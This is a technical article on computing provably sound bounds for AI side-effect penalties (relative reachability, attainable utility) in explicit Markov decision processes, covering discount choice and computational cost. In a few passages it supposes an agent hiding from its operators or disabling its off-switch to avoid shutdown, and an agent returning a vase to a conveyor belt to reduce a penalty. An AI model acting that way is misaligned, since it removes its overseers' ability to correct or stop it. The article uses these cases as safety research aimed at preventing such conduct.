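# Computing sound bounds on discounted reachability and optimal auxiliary values in explicit world models

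## The quantities to be computed and what makes a bound sound

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings although its task did not require it, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Designers cannot list every such change in advance, so several research groups have proposed general penalties that lower an agent's reward when an action changes what the agent could still reach or achieve. Applying such a penalty exactly requires computing many optimal values, each measuring how quickly and surely the agent could reach a given state if it pursued nothing else. Exact values often take too much computation, and the usual substitute is a lower and an upper bound. A safety argument can rely on these bounds only if there is a proof that the true value lies between them.

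### A world model small enough to list

An explicit world model is a finite Markov decision process (MDP) written out in full. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent and, for each state and action, the probability of every next state. Earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities.

In a simple example model, a robot handles a glass that is in one of three states: on the table, on the shelf, or broken. The robot has three actions. *Wait* leaves the glass where it is. *Fast* moves it from the table to the shelf with probability 0.9 and breaks it with probability 0.1. *Slow* moves it from the table to the shelf with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it on the table. A glass on the shelf stays there whatever the robot does, and a broken glass stays broken. The whole model fits in a table of nine rows, one for each pair of state and action.

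A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. More general policies can choose actions at random or based on past states, but *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) uses the simple kind to compute the best probability of reaching a goal, and it suffices for the values here too. A value function gives, for each state, the expected total reward from that state onward under some policy, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is the discount factor. The optimal value function is the value function of the best policy. A Q-value is the value of taking a given action a in a state and acting as well as possible from then on.

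Suppose the robot earns a single reward of 1 when the glass arrives on the shelf, and γ is 0.9. *Fast* is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Repeating *slow* until it works has value v, where v = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v), so v is about 0.818, which is slightly better. The optimal value of the table state is therefore 0.818. The Q-values there are 0.818 for *slow*, 0.81 for *fast* and 0.736 for *wait*, because waiting delays the reward by one step and rules out no later action.

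### Discounted reachability

A reward that pays only for arriving at one state measures how reachable that state is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the discounted reachability of a target y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under π, and γ, the reachability discount factor, is above 0 and at most 1. Runs that never arrive contribute zero. The same quantity obeys a recursion:

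R(y; y) = 1, and for x ≠ y, R(x; y) = γ · max over actions a of Σ p(z | x, a) · R(z; y),

where the sum runs over all states z and p(z | x, a) is the probability of landing in z. In words, the agent pays one factor of γ for the step, lands somewhere, and continues from there as well as it can. The 0.818 above is R(table; shelf).

With γ = 1, the definition gives the largest probability of ever reaching y, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability approaches this number as γ approaches 1. In the glass model this probability is 1, because *slow* eventually succeeds. Delay therefore counts as a loss only when γ < 1.

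### From values to penalties

A penalty compares the state the agent has brought about, s, with a baseline state s′, which stands for what would have happened by default. The agent receives its task reward minus β · d(s; s′), where d measures the deviation and β sets its weight. Krakovna and colleagues discuss three baselines. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to interfere with changes it did not cause. In one of their gridworlds, it takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a hungry human can eat it. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted from inaction all along, the agent has a reason to rescue a vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. The choice of baseline changes which states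 are compared, but not the kind of values to compute.

For the deviation itself, one could take 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This measure hits its maximum of 1 as soon as anything irreversible happens, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state in the model. It is the average drop in reachability from the baseline state to the current one:

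d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is their number. States that have become easier to reach count as zero. The price of the finer measure is computational, since every state is now a target.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace target states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent never pursues and which only serve to measure what it could still achieve. Write Q_i(s, a) for the optimal Q-value of auxiliary reward i, and ∅ for doing nothing. The attainable utility penalty for taking action a in state s is

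Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| divided by Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

with both sums over the auxiliary rewards. The divisor keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the rewards, and a weight λ then plays the part of β. Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random by default, and found that as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their gridworlds.

Because of the absolute value, the penalty counts gains in auxiliary value as well as losses. In the glass model, with arrival on the shelf as the only auxiliary reward, *fast* incurs a penalty of (0.81 − 0.736)/0.736 = 0.1 although it destroys no option on average. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with the example of an agent that expects a shutdown. Hiding from its operators would raise its auxiliary values relative to doing nothing, and a penalty on decreases alone would not cover this.

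A comparison one step ahead can also miss most of an effect. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing has a Q-value of γ/(1 − γ), because under an optimal policy the agent can still disable the switch a step later. The difference is only 1, while the full difference between staying on and shutting down is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. To fix this, they simulate further inaction after each of the two choices and compare the values of the final states. This requires the same kind of value at more states. Krakovna and colleagues express both measures as a weighted sum of some function of value differences, which makes it possible to bound them with a common method.

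### The value of future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive nearly the same sum differently. They suppose that after the current task the agent gets a second one, which is to reach an unknown goal state from whatever state the first task ended in. Every state is equally likely to be the goal. If N_i(s) is the number of steps the best policy takes from s to goal i, the future-task value of s is the average of E[γ^N_i(s)] over all goals, which is the average discounted reachability from s. The agent receives a multiple of this value as a bonus.

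Using this bonus unchanged brings back the sushi problem, because the agent gains whenever it stops others from using things up. So the 2020 paper adds a reference agent that starts from the baseline state, and the bonus for a goal counts only once both agents have reached it. The value for goal i becomes E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))].

In a deterministic model the step counts are ordinary numbers, n from the current state and n′ from the baseline. The value is then γ^max(n, n′), the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′. The relative reachability penalty for the same goal is max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n), which equals γ^n′ minus that smaller number. In the 2020 paper the baseline policy runs from the start of the episode, so the agent's actions cannot change γ^n′. Raising the bonus therefore lowers the penalty by the same amount, and Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the two give the same incentives in deterministic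 models.

The identity can fail when the model has randomness. Suppose that from either state the best policy reaches the goal in one step with probability 1/2 and otherwise never reaches it. Both reachabilities are γ/2, so the drop is zero. But the two agents' outcomes are independent, so both reach the goal with probability only 1/4, and the future-task value is γ/4 rather than γ/2. Bounds on one quantity therefore do not carry over to the other in such models.

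### Two vases by hand

An appendix to the 2018 paper works through a model small enough to check by hand. It has two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. At each step the agent can break either vase or do nothing, and broken vases stay broken. The agent breaks the first vase, and the baseline state is "both intact".

| Target state | Reachability from both intact | Reachability from first broken | Drop |
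|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only first broken | γ | 1 | 0 |
| Only second broken | γ | 0 | γ |
| Both broken | γ² | γ | 0 |

The second and fourth targets have become easier to reach, so their drops count as zero. The average is (1 + γ)/4, which is 0.475 at γ = 0.9 and 1/2 without a discount. If the agent had broken both vases, the average would be (1 + 2γ)/4, or 3/4 without a discount, so the measure counts the second vase. The cruder measure 1 − R(s; s′) is 1 in both cases.

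The identity for future tasks also holds in this example. Taking the smaller reachability in each row and averaging gives (γ + γ²)/4. An agent that leaves the vases alone gets (1 + 2γ + γ²)/4. The difference is (1 + γ)/4, which equals the relative reachability penalty.

### Sound bounds and their look-alikes

A sound bound is a computed number with a proof that it lies on the stated side of the true value in the given model. If 0.80 is a sound lower bound on R(table; shelf) and 0.83 is a sound upper bound, the true value lies between them and the gap is 0.03. A wide gap makes the result weak, but not wrong. For example, zero and one are sound but useless bounds on every reachability.

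Most published experiments with these penalties used estimates. Krakovna and colleagues initially treated every state as unreachable from every other and updated the reachability estimates as their agent discovered transitions. In a deterministic world, these estimates can be too low but never too high, because any path built from observed transitions exists. But the penalty subtracts one reachability from another, so the difference can be too high or too low when both estimates are too low. Turner and colleagues learned their Q-values by trial and error. They prove that the learning converges with probability 1, but this does not bound the error at the point when training stops.

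A number that has stopped changing is more deceptive. The standard algorithm for optimal values is value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best one-step expectation of its successors' values. One pass over all states is a sweep. Programs commonly stop when a sweep changes the values by less than some threshold, often one in a million, and report the result as though the threshold were the error. For reachability without a discount, Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that the threshold and the error have in general no formal relation. In their five-state example, the true probability is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, the algorithm stops at 0.42, an error of 0.08. With a threshold of 0.008, it stops at about 0.474, an error of about 0.026. Each late sweep closes one fifth of the remaining distance to the true value, so the error is four times the last change. If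 each sweep closed a thousandth of the distance, the error would be 999 times the last change.

Value iteration started from zero approaches the true value from below, so in exact arithmetic 0.42 is a sound lower bound. But the claim that the true value lies within 0.05 of it is unsound.

A high-probability statement is a different sort of guarantee. With a fixed policy, one can simulate the model many times and count how often the agent reaches the target. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, review methods that turn such counts into confidence intervals. By one classical inequality, 18,445 runs suffice for an interval of plus or minus 0.01 at 95% confidence. They call a procedure sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, and they find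 that many existing tools do not meet this standard. This sense of the word is legitimate but weaker than the one used here, because a procedure that satisfies it may still produce an interval that misses the true value, and one cannot tell this from the interval. Relative reachability involves many targets, and with a thousand of them and a separate 95% interval for each, as many as fifty wrong intervals would be no surprise. Raising the confidence of each interval takes more runs and never reduces the chance of a miss to zero.

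### Sound in the model, and why a verifier needs it

A proof about a model does not cover errors in the model. Suppose the real room contains a pot of glue that lets the agent mend a broken vase in one step, but the four-state model omits this. In the real room, the drop for "both intact" is only 1 − γ, the drop for "only second broken" is γ − γ², and the penalty for breaking the first vase is (1 − γ²)/4. At γ = 0.9 this penalty is 0.0475. The model gives 0.475, which is exact for the model but ten times too high for the room. An omitted hazard could instead make a penalty too low. If only the sizes of the probabilities are in doubt, an interval MDP, which gives each probability as a range, can include that doubt in the bounds, but the bounds still do not account for transitions that nobody thought of.

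In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make this dependence on a model explicit. They propose AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. On their scale of verifiers from 0 to 10, level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability is no higher than the bound. Checking a limit on side effects also requires a sound bound. If the specification caps relative reachability at 0.1, a sound upper bound of 0.09 shows that the system meets the cap in that model, but an estimate of 0.09 does not, because the true value could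 be higher.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent that accepts correction and shutdown by ranking five separate objectives. The fourth is an impact term, a version of the attainable utility penalty for an agent that is unsure which state it is in. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. This limit rises with the largest error in the agent's estimate of its combined reward. Because that reward includes the impact term, calculating the limit requires a bound on the error in the computed impact.

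## Choosing the discount factor that decides what counts as lost

A bound on a side-effect penalty holds for one value of the reachability discount factor γ, and changing γ can reverse which of two accidents gets the larger penalty. With γ = 1, an action is penalized only if it lowers the chance of ever reaching some state. When γ is below 1, the penalty also counts delays, but it is very small for cutting off a state that was already far away. Krakovna and colleagues describe the difference in terms of reversibility. If the penalty measures how hard it is to return to the baseline, then γ = 1 penalizes only irreversible changes, and discounting penalizes reversible ones as well.

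### What the number stands for

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) treat the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. For a target state y, this means that the opportunity to reach it has a 1 − γ chance of closing permanently at each step. The chance that it is still open after N steps is γ^N, so R(x; y) is the largest probability of reaching y before the opportunity closes. The opportunity lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

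The discount factor γ applies once per model step, so its meaning depends on how long a step lasts. If a modeller replaces one-minute steps with one-second steps, a discount of 0.99 has to become 0.99 to the power 1/60, or about 0.99983, to keep the same meaning. A value of γ copied from another paper therefore means little without the step length in both models.

### Two accidents that change places

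In a deterministic model, as in the comparison with future tasks, a target that is n′ steps from the baseline state and n steps from the current state has a drop of max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n). The drop is γ^n′ if the target becomes permanently unreachable and γ^n′ · (1 − γ) if it moves one step further away.

An accident might permanently cut off a state that was 1,000 steps away, or it might only move a state from one step away to two. At γ = 0.99, the penalty before dividing by the number of states is 0.00004 for the permanent loss and 0.0099 for the delay. An agent that minimizes this penalty would therefore permanently cut off two hundred such distant states rather than cause the one-step delay. At γ = 0.999, the permanent loss has the larger penalty, at 0.37 compared with 0.001 for the delay.

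The two penalties are equal when γ^999 = 1 − γ, which gives a discount of about 0.9948. Krakovna and colleagues ran their discounted agents below this value, at 0.99, while Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability above it, at 0.996. These two settings therefore rank the two accidents in opposite order.

| γ | Average life of an opportunity (steps) | Distance at which reachability falls below 0.001 (steps) | Cost of losing a state 1,000 steps away | Cost of moving a state from one step away to two |
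|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 135 | below 10^−22 | 0.0475 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 | 0.00004 | 0.0099 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 1,724 | 0.018 | 0.0040 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 | 0.37 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | no limit | never | 1 | 0 |

The third column comes from solving γ^n = ε for n. Reachability falls below ε once the distance exceeds

ln(1/ε) / (−ln γ),

which for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001 gives 688 steps. The limit holds in models with randomness too. If every route from the baseline state to a target takes at least n steps, its reachability from there is at most γ^n, and no action can lower it by more than that. All targets beyond 688 steps together add less than 0.001 to relative reachability at γ = 0.99, however many of them the agent destroys.

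Whether giving distant states so little weight is a fault depends on what the penalty is for. If nobody will use the room after the next ten minutes, a state an hour away may deserve no weight. But if the agent burns the only copy of a document that someone will need next month, a penalty with γ = 0.99 per second is practically zero.

### What happens as γ approaches 1

As noted in the first section, discounted reachability approaches the largest probability of ever reaching the target as γ approaches 1. For a fixed policy, this is because runs that never arrive contribute zero at every γ below 1, while N is finite in runs that do arrive, so γ^N tends to 1. The average over all runs therefore tends to the probability of arriving.

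The maximum over policies needs more care because the best policy can change with γ. Krakovna and colleagues address this in an appendix, but their proof assumes that the limit exists. Bounding R from above and below removes the need for that assumption. Since γ^N is at most 1, no policy's discounted value exceeds its probability of arriving, so R at any γ < 1 is at most R at γ = 1. R at γ is also at least the discounted value of the policy with the highest probability of arriving, held fixed as γ changes. This lower bound tends to R at γ = 1 as γ tends to 1, so R at γ does too.

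By the same reasoning, R never falls as γ rises, because γ^N never falls for any N. A sound lower bound on R at γ = 0.99 therefore also holds at 0.999 and at 1, and an upper bound at γ = 1 also holds at every smaller γ.

The limit result does not tell us how close to 1 the discount must be before the two quantities are close to each other. Suppose an action succeeds with probability p at each attempt and otherwise changes nothing. Repeating it until it works has the value

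γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

When p is one in a million, the discounted reachability value is 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, 0.001 at γ = 0.999, only 0.5 at γ = 0.999999, and exactly 1 at γ = 1.

This example also shows the problem with γ = 1. We can extend the glass model with a jammed shelf, on which *fast* always breaks the glass and *slow* works one time in a million. The jam increases the average time *slow* takes from two steps to a million, which is more than eleven days at one step per second. The probability of eventually getting the glass onto the shelf is 1 in both cases, so the undiscounted penalty for jamming the shelf includes nothing for this target. At γ = 0.99, the target's reachability drops from 0.98 to 0.0001. The undiscounted measure counts an option as fully kept if the agent is certain to get there eventually, even if that takes longer than anyone will be around to use it.

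A discount slightly below 1 would seem to combine the two virtues, and in a sense it does. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for language models, where the goal is a correct answer and each token of reasoning is a step. If p is a policy's probability of success and L is the average number of steps in its successful runs, then for γ near 1 its discounted value is approximately

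p · (1 − (1 − γ) · L).

Ayoub and colleagues start counting one step later, so their formula has L − 1. The leading term is the chance of success. Ayoub and colleagues prove that policies that remain optimal for all γ close enough to 1 maximize the chance of success and, among those that do, minimize the average length of a successful run.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the length of the runs. Ayoub and colleagues limit every run to H steps and bound the error of the approximation by (1 − γ)² · (H − 1)(H − 2)/2. For runs of up to 1,000 steps, this bound is about 50 at γ = 0.99, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1, and 0.005 at γ = 0.9999. It is therefore safe to read discounted values as ranking policies first by chance of success and then by speed only if 1 − γ is small compared with 1/H. With a lower γ, a quick route that often fails can have a higher value than a slow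 one that always works.

### Where the best policies stop changing

The glass model has a switch of this kind. From the table, *fast* is worth 0.9γ and repeating *slow* is worth 0.5γ/(1 − 0.5γ), which are equal at γ = 8/9. Below that value, the best way to reach the shelf is *fast*, which breaks a glass one time in ten. For every γ between 8/9 and 1, it is better to repeat *slow*, which never breaks one.

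Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest discount factor above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes. Every finite MDP has one, and it is less than 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the standard proof. For a fixed policy, the values solve a system of linear equations with γ in the coefficients, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different ratios of polynomials can agree at only finitely many points. Since there are only finitely many policies, the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, and the last segment extends to 1.

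The best policy can change more than once as the discount factor γ rises, which divides the range of γ into several segments. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction that turns any polynomial with whole-number coefficients into a small deterministic model. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of zero, or go round a loop whose rewards are the coefficients. If the loop has three steps with rewards 3, −10 and 8, its value has the same sign as 3 − 10γ + 8γ², which is positive below γ = 0.5, negative between 0.5 and 0.75, and positive again above 0.75. With an auxiliary reward like this one, someone who tested only γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.9 would find that going round the loop is best at both, and could easily conclude that it is also best in between.

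If one knew the Blackwell discount factor, one could choose γ just above it and be sure of the policies that are best in the long run. Allamigeon and colleagues give the sharpest general limits on it so far. Suppose a model has n states, whole-number rewards no larger than W in absolute value, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. Then its Blackwell discount factor is at most K/(K + 1), where

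K = 4 · W · M^(n−1) · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋),

and the last factor is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounded down. To apply this to reachability, let the target pay 1 per step and make it impossible to leave. This multiplies every reachability by the same number and changes no policy's rank. In the glass model n = 3, M = 10 and W = 1, so K = 2,400 and the limit is 0.9996. The true value is 0.889.

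The formula is impractical for larger models. With 100 states and probabilities that are multiples of 1/10, the limit differs from 1 by about 10^−129, but standard computer arithmetic cannot represent differences from 1 much below 10^−16. A better proof would not help much, because Allamigeon and colleagues also construct models in which the optimal policy last changes at a discount factor extremely close to 1. In one, the agent can either stay put for no reward or collect a reward of 1 with a 1/M chance of entering a chain of states. At each state in the chain, it moves further along with probability 1/M and otherwise returns to the start. At the end of the chain, it receives a reward of −1 at every step forever. With 21 states and M = 2, collecting the reward is optimal up to a discount factor of about 0.999999, and staying put is optimal above that.

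A designer can also avoid choosing a number for γ. *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions* (Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, 2025) computes with ratios of polynomials in γ. This finds the policies that are best for all γ near 1, but it does not determine how heavily to penalize delay.

The Blackwell discount factor is also too narrow a criterion for a penalty, because it concerns only the best policy for one target or one auxiliary reward. In a deterministic model, the best policy for reaching a target is to take the shortest path, whatever γ is. Yet the two accidents above can both happen in such a model, and their order still flips at γ = 0.9948.

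The algebra does extend to penalties, though. Once γ is above the Blackwell discount factor of every target, each reachability is a fixed ratio of polynomials in γ, and when γ is close enough to 1, each drop either stays positive or stays at zero. The difference between two penalties is then also a ratio of polynomials and changes sign only finitely often, so the order of any two accidents stops changing before γ reaches 1. That order may not show at γ = 1 itself, where two accidents that only cause delays both have zero penalty. For any γ just below 1, the one with the greater total delay has the larger penalty.

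### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the effect of the discount in small gridworlds, using an agent that learns a table of action values by trial and error. They tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure, and for the reachability measures they compared γ = 0.99 with γ = 1. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty they tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that performed best. They scaled performance so that the desired behaviour scores 1 and the undesired behaviour 0.

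The discount mattered most in the world with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt before it falls and breaks, and the episode lasts 20 steps. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent scored 0 because it put the vase back on the belt. With γ = 1 and a penalty on decreases only, it left the vase safely off the belt.

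This happens because discounting penalizes delay. In the baseline the vase breaks. An agent that has rescued it can still reach every state with a broken vase, but first it has to put the vase back on the belt and wait. At γ = 0.99 these extra steps count as a small loss at every moment that the vase is safe. At γ = 1 they add no loss, so there is nothing to undo. The agent has already collected its reward and moving carries no penalty in this world, so any positive loss, however small, makes putting the vase back worthwhile. This is probably why none of the eight weights helped.

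Two other results limit what this shows about γ. When the penalty counted increases in reachability as well as decreases, the agent put the vase back even at γ = 1, because rescuing the vase makes new states reachable. With the stepwise inaction baseline, every version of the penalty scored well at both discounts. The agent therefore puts the vase back only when the baseline keeps penalizing the rescue and either γ is below 1 or the penalty counts increases. Krakovna and colleagues report that the discount made little difference in the sushi world.

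Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour at γ = 0.996, using relative reachability with the inaction baseline and an agent that planned with a perfect model. The result therefore probably does not depend on learning errors or on the specific value 0.99.

Using the stepwise baseline to keep a discount from doing harm has a drawback. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue against that baseline with a different example. An agent opens the door to go to the shop, and unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door, while the inaction baseline does. A designer who picks the inaction baseline for this reason has to choose between γ = 1, which does not penalize delays, and a discount, which can make the agent undo its own good work. The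 published experiments don't show which is worse.

Turner and colleagues varied γ for the attainable utility penalty, using the model-free version of their agent. At low values, the penalty discouraged almost any movement, which follows from the definition. At γ = 0.5, the first two rewards carry three quarters of the total weight in an auxiliary value. The auxiliary rewards are random numbers assigned to states, so moving one square changes the values substantially. At γ = 0.996, the first twenty rewards carry less than 8% of the weight, so the agent's current position affects the values much less.

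In the world where the agent has to get past a crate without pushing it irretrievably into a corner, the best value of γ was about 0.996, and performance fell as γ moved closer to 1. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the agent having only 6,000 episodes to learn the auxiliary values, which takes more experience the closer γ is to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the data some learning methods need grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would therefore require a thousand times as much data. For strategy iteration, which works from a known model, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

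The movement penalty at low γ comes from the exact values, so it will also appear in an explicit world model. The decline near 1 comes from the training budget, and there is no reason to expect it when a program computes the values from a listed model, although some algorithms converge more slowly there. The figure of 0.996 is therefore a poor default for computed values. The learning rule of Turner and colleagues also applies the same γ to the auxiliary rewards and the agent's own objective, so their sweep changed both how patient the agent was and how it measured side effects. Krakovna and colleagues use a separate discount for reachability, so either discount can change without the other.

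### A procedure for choosing γ

None of this gives a value of γ that is right for every model. The most defensible starting point seems to be how long an option has to stay usable, because the people affected can state that without knowing anything about discounting.

If this time is T steps, setting γ^T = 1/2 gives a state T steps away half the weight of one that is immediately available. Suppose a robot in a laboratory acts once per second, and the staff want anything they could have used during an eight-hour working day to remain usable within one working day. Then T is 28,800 and γ is about 0.999976. At γ = 0.99, a state more than eleven and a half minutes away would have less than a thousandth of the weight of an immediately available one.

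With this choice, the best policy for the discounted target arrives within the T-step deadline with probability at least 2R − 1, and no policy does so with probability above 2R. The best chance of meeting the deadline is therefore at least 0.8 when R is 0.9 and at most 0.2 when R is 0.1. A designer who cares only about a hard deadline could compute the probability of meeting it directly, but the published penalties use a different quantity.

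The next step is to repeat the computation at other discount factors. Since 1/(1 − γ) sets the time scale, it makes sense to change 1 − γ by factors of ten. For the laboratory robot, this means using γ = 0.99976 and γ = 0.9999976 as well as the chosen value. The comparison should also include γ = 1, because only that value isolates the losses that no amount of time would repair.

Testing only a handful of discount factors can miss changes in the verdict. In the loop with rewards 3, −10 and 8, for example, the verdict can change and change back between two tested values. For reachability, many of these untested ranges can be covered because R never falls as γ rises, so each reachability between two tested discounts lies between its values at those discounts. Subtracting the current reachability at the lower discount from the baseline reachability at the higher one therefore gives an upper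 bound on the drop anywhere between them. The same method works for auxiliary values if the rewards are never negative.

Of the two accidents, the permanent loss is worse than the delay at every discount from 0.996 to 0.999, and testing only those two values is enough to prove it. The permanent loss lowers the value by at least 0.018, the amount at 0.996, while the delay lowers it by at most 0.999 − 0.996², or about 0.007. From 0.99 to 0.996, the same method puts the reduction between 0.00004 and 0.018 for the permanent loss and at no more than 0.016 for the delay. These ranges must overlap because the order flips at 0.9948. Testing more discounts in between would narrow down where the flip occurs.

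The published result should give the penalty at the chosen γ, the reason for choosing that γ, and the length of a step. It should also list any change within the tested range of γ in how two actions rank or in whether an action stays under a cap. For the two accidents, it would report that the delay is worse at γ = 0.99, that the permanent loss is worse from 0.996 upwards, and that the delay has zero penalty at γ = 1.

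## Estimating the cost and sharing work between targets

The choice of γ also determines much of the computation required. At γ = 0.99, the standard method needs 688 sweeps to bring the values for one target within 0.001 of their true values. At the laboratory robot's γ of 0.999976, it needs about 287,000. The next section explains why this many suffice. The rest of the computation depends on the size of the model and how many separate optimisations the penalty requires.

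Most of the counts below are for a model with 10,000 states, five actions in each state and two possible outcomes for each action. This model has 100,000 listed transitions, and a sweep takes one multiplication per transition. Running times are based on a billion multiplications or table look-ups per second, a plausible speed for one processor core.

### Deterministic models need one search per source

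In a deterministic model, R(x; y) is γ to the power of the shortest distance from x to y. A breadth-first search finds these distances by visiting all states one step from x, then all states two steps away, and so on. One search follows each transition at most once and gives the reachability of every target from x.

Relative reachability compares the current state with the baseline state, so judging one action takes two searches. In a deterministic model with a million states and five actions per state, the two searches make ten million look-ups and take about a hundredth of a second. They find exact whole-number distances, so the upper and lower bounds are equal, apart from rounding when a program raises γ to a power.

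An agent that plans with the penalty needs it at every state it considers, which in the worst case requires a search from every state. For the million-state model, the full table takes 5 × 10^12 look-ups, or about 83 minutes. Storage is the harder limit, because the table's 10^12 entries take 8 terabytes at the usual eight bytes each. Storing distances as two-byte whole numbers reduces this to 2 terabytes. At γ = 0.99, a search can also stop after 688 steps, since any state not yet found has a reachability between 0 and 0.001.

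In a dense deterministic model, where a typical state has direct transitions to a large share of the others, n searches take time proportional to n³. *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (Uznański, 2026) reaches n^2.5 by extending the technique that had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) improves this to n^2.4999. Sparse models gain almost nothing, because n searches already take only a few operations for each of the n² entries that any method has to write. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also call the constants hidden in their own bounds enormous.

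### Models with randomness need one optimisation per target

A forward search fails when actions have random outcomes, because an action's value depends on what the agent does after each outcome, which in turn depends on the target. In the glass model at γ = 0.9, the best way to reach "shelf" from the table is to repeat *slow*, but the best way to reach "broken" is *fast*, with a reachability of 0.09, so no single policy is optimal for both targets.

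Value iteration works backwards from one target y and produces R(x; y) for every starting state x. In a table of these values with a row for each starting state and a column for each target, each run fills one column, whereas a breadth-first search in a deterministic model fills one row. The penalty compares two rows, so judging a single action in a model with randomness requires all n columns, which means computing the whole table.

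For the 10,000-state model at γ = 0.99, this means 10,000 targets × 100,000 transitions × 688 sweeps, or about 7 × 10^11 multiplications for each set of bounds. The lower bounds take eleven minutes, and the upper bounds take another eleven. At the laboratory robot's discount, each set takes more than three days. With a million states and ten million transitions, each set at γ = 0.99 requires 7 × 10^15 multiplications, or about 80 days. The targets are independent, so a thousand cores could finish in two hours.

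To judge one action, a program can process the targets one at a time and keep only two values from each column of the table, one for the current state and one for the baseline. For a million states, these values take up 16 megabytes, compared with 8 terabytes for the full table.

### Auxiliary rewards and future tasks

The attainable utility penalty needs one optimisation per auxiliary reward. With the 30 rewards that Turner and colleagues used by default, the 10,000-state model takes 2 × 10^9 multiplications, or two seconds. The resulting Q-values can be used for every state and action. The accuracy is not quite comparable, because at γ = 0.99 an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 can have a value of up to 100, and 688 sweeps reduce the error to 0.1, a thousandth of that range. Reducing it to 0.001 takes 1,146 sweeps.

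Allowing for delayed effects adds a little. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V(s) by a weighted average of the values along the path that the world would follow if the agent did nothing from s onwards, with weight (1 − γ)γ^k on the state k steps later. If W(s) is this average, then

W(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · (expected W at the next state under inaction).

This equation contains no maximum over actions. A sweep for it uses only the do-nothing action's transitions, which are a fifth of the list, so solving it adds about a fifth of the original optimisation's computation for each target or reward.

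The future-task value could take far more computation. For each goal, Krakovna and colleagues define it by a recursion over pairs of states, one for the agent and one for the reference agent that started from the baseline. A model with 10,000 states has 100 million pairs. Each pair has 20 transitions, because the agent has ten possible outcomes over its five actions and the reference agent has two. Computing the value for all goals takes about 1.4 × 10^16 multiplications, or 160 days.

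There is a way around the pairs if both agents simply follow the best policy for the goal. Let F(t) be the probability that the agent has arrived by step t, and F′(t) the same for the reference agent. Because the two move independently,

E[γ^max(N, N′)] = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · F(t) · F′(t),

with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. One sweep with the policy held fixed turns the arrival probabilities for step t into those for step t + 1, for all states at once. Stopping after T terms leaves out at most γ^T.

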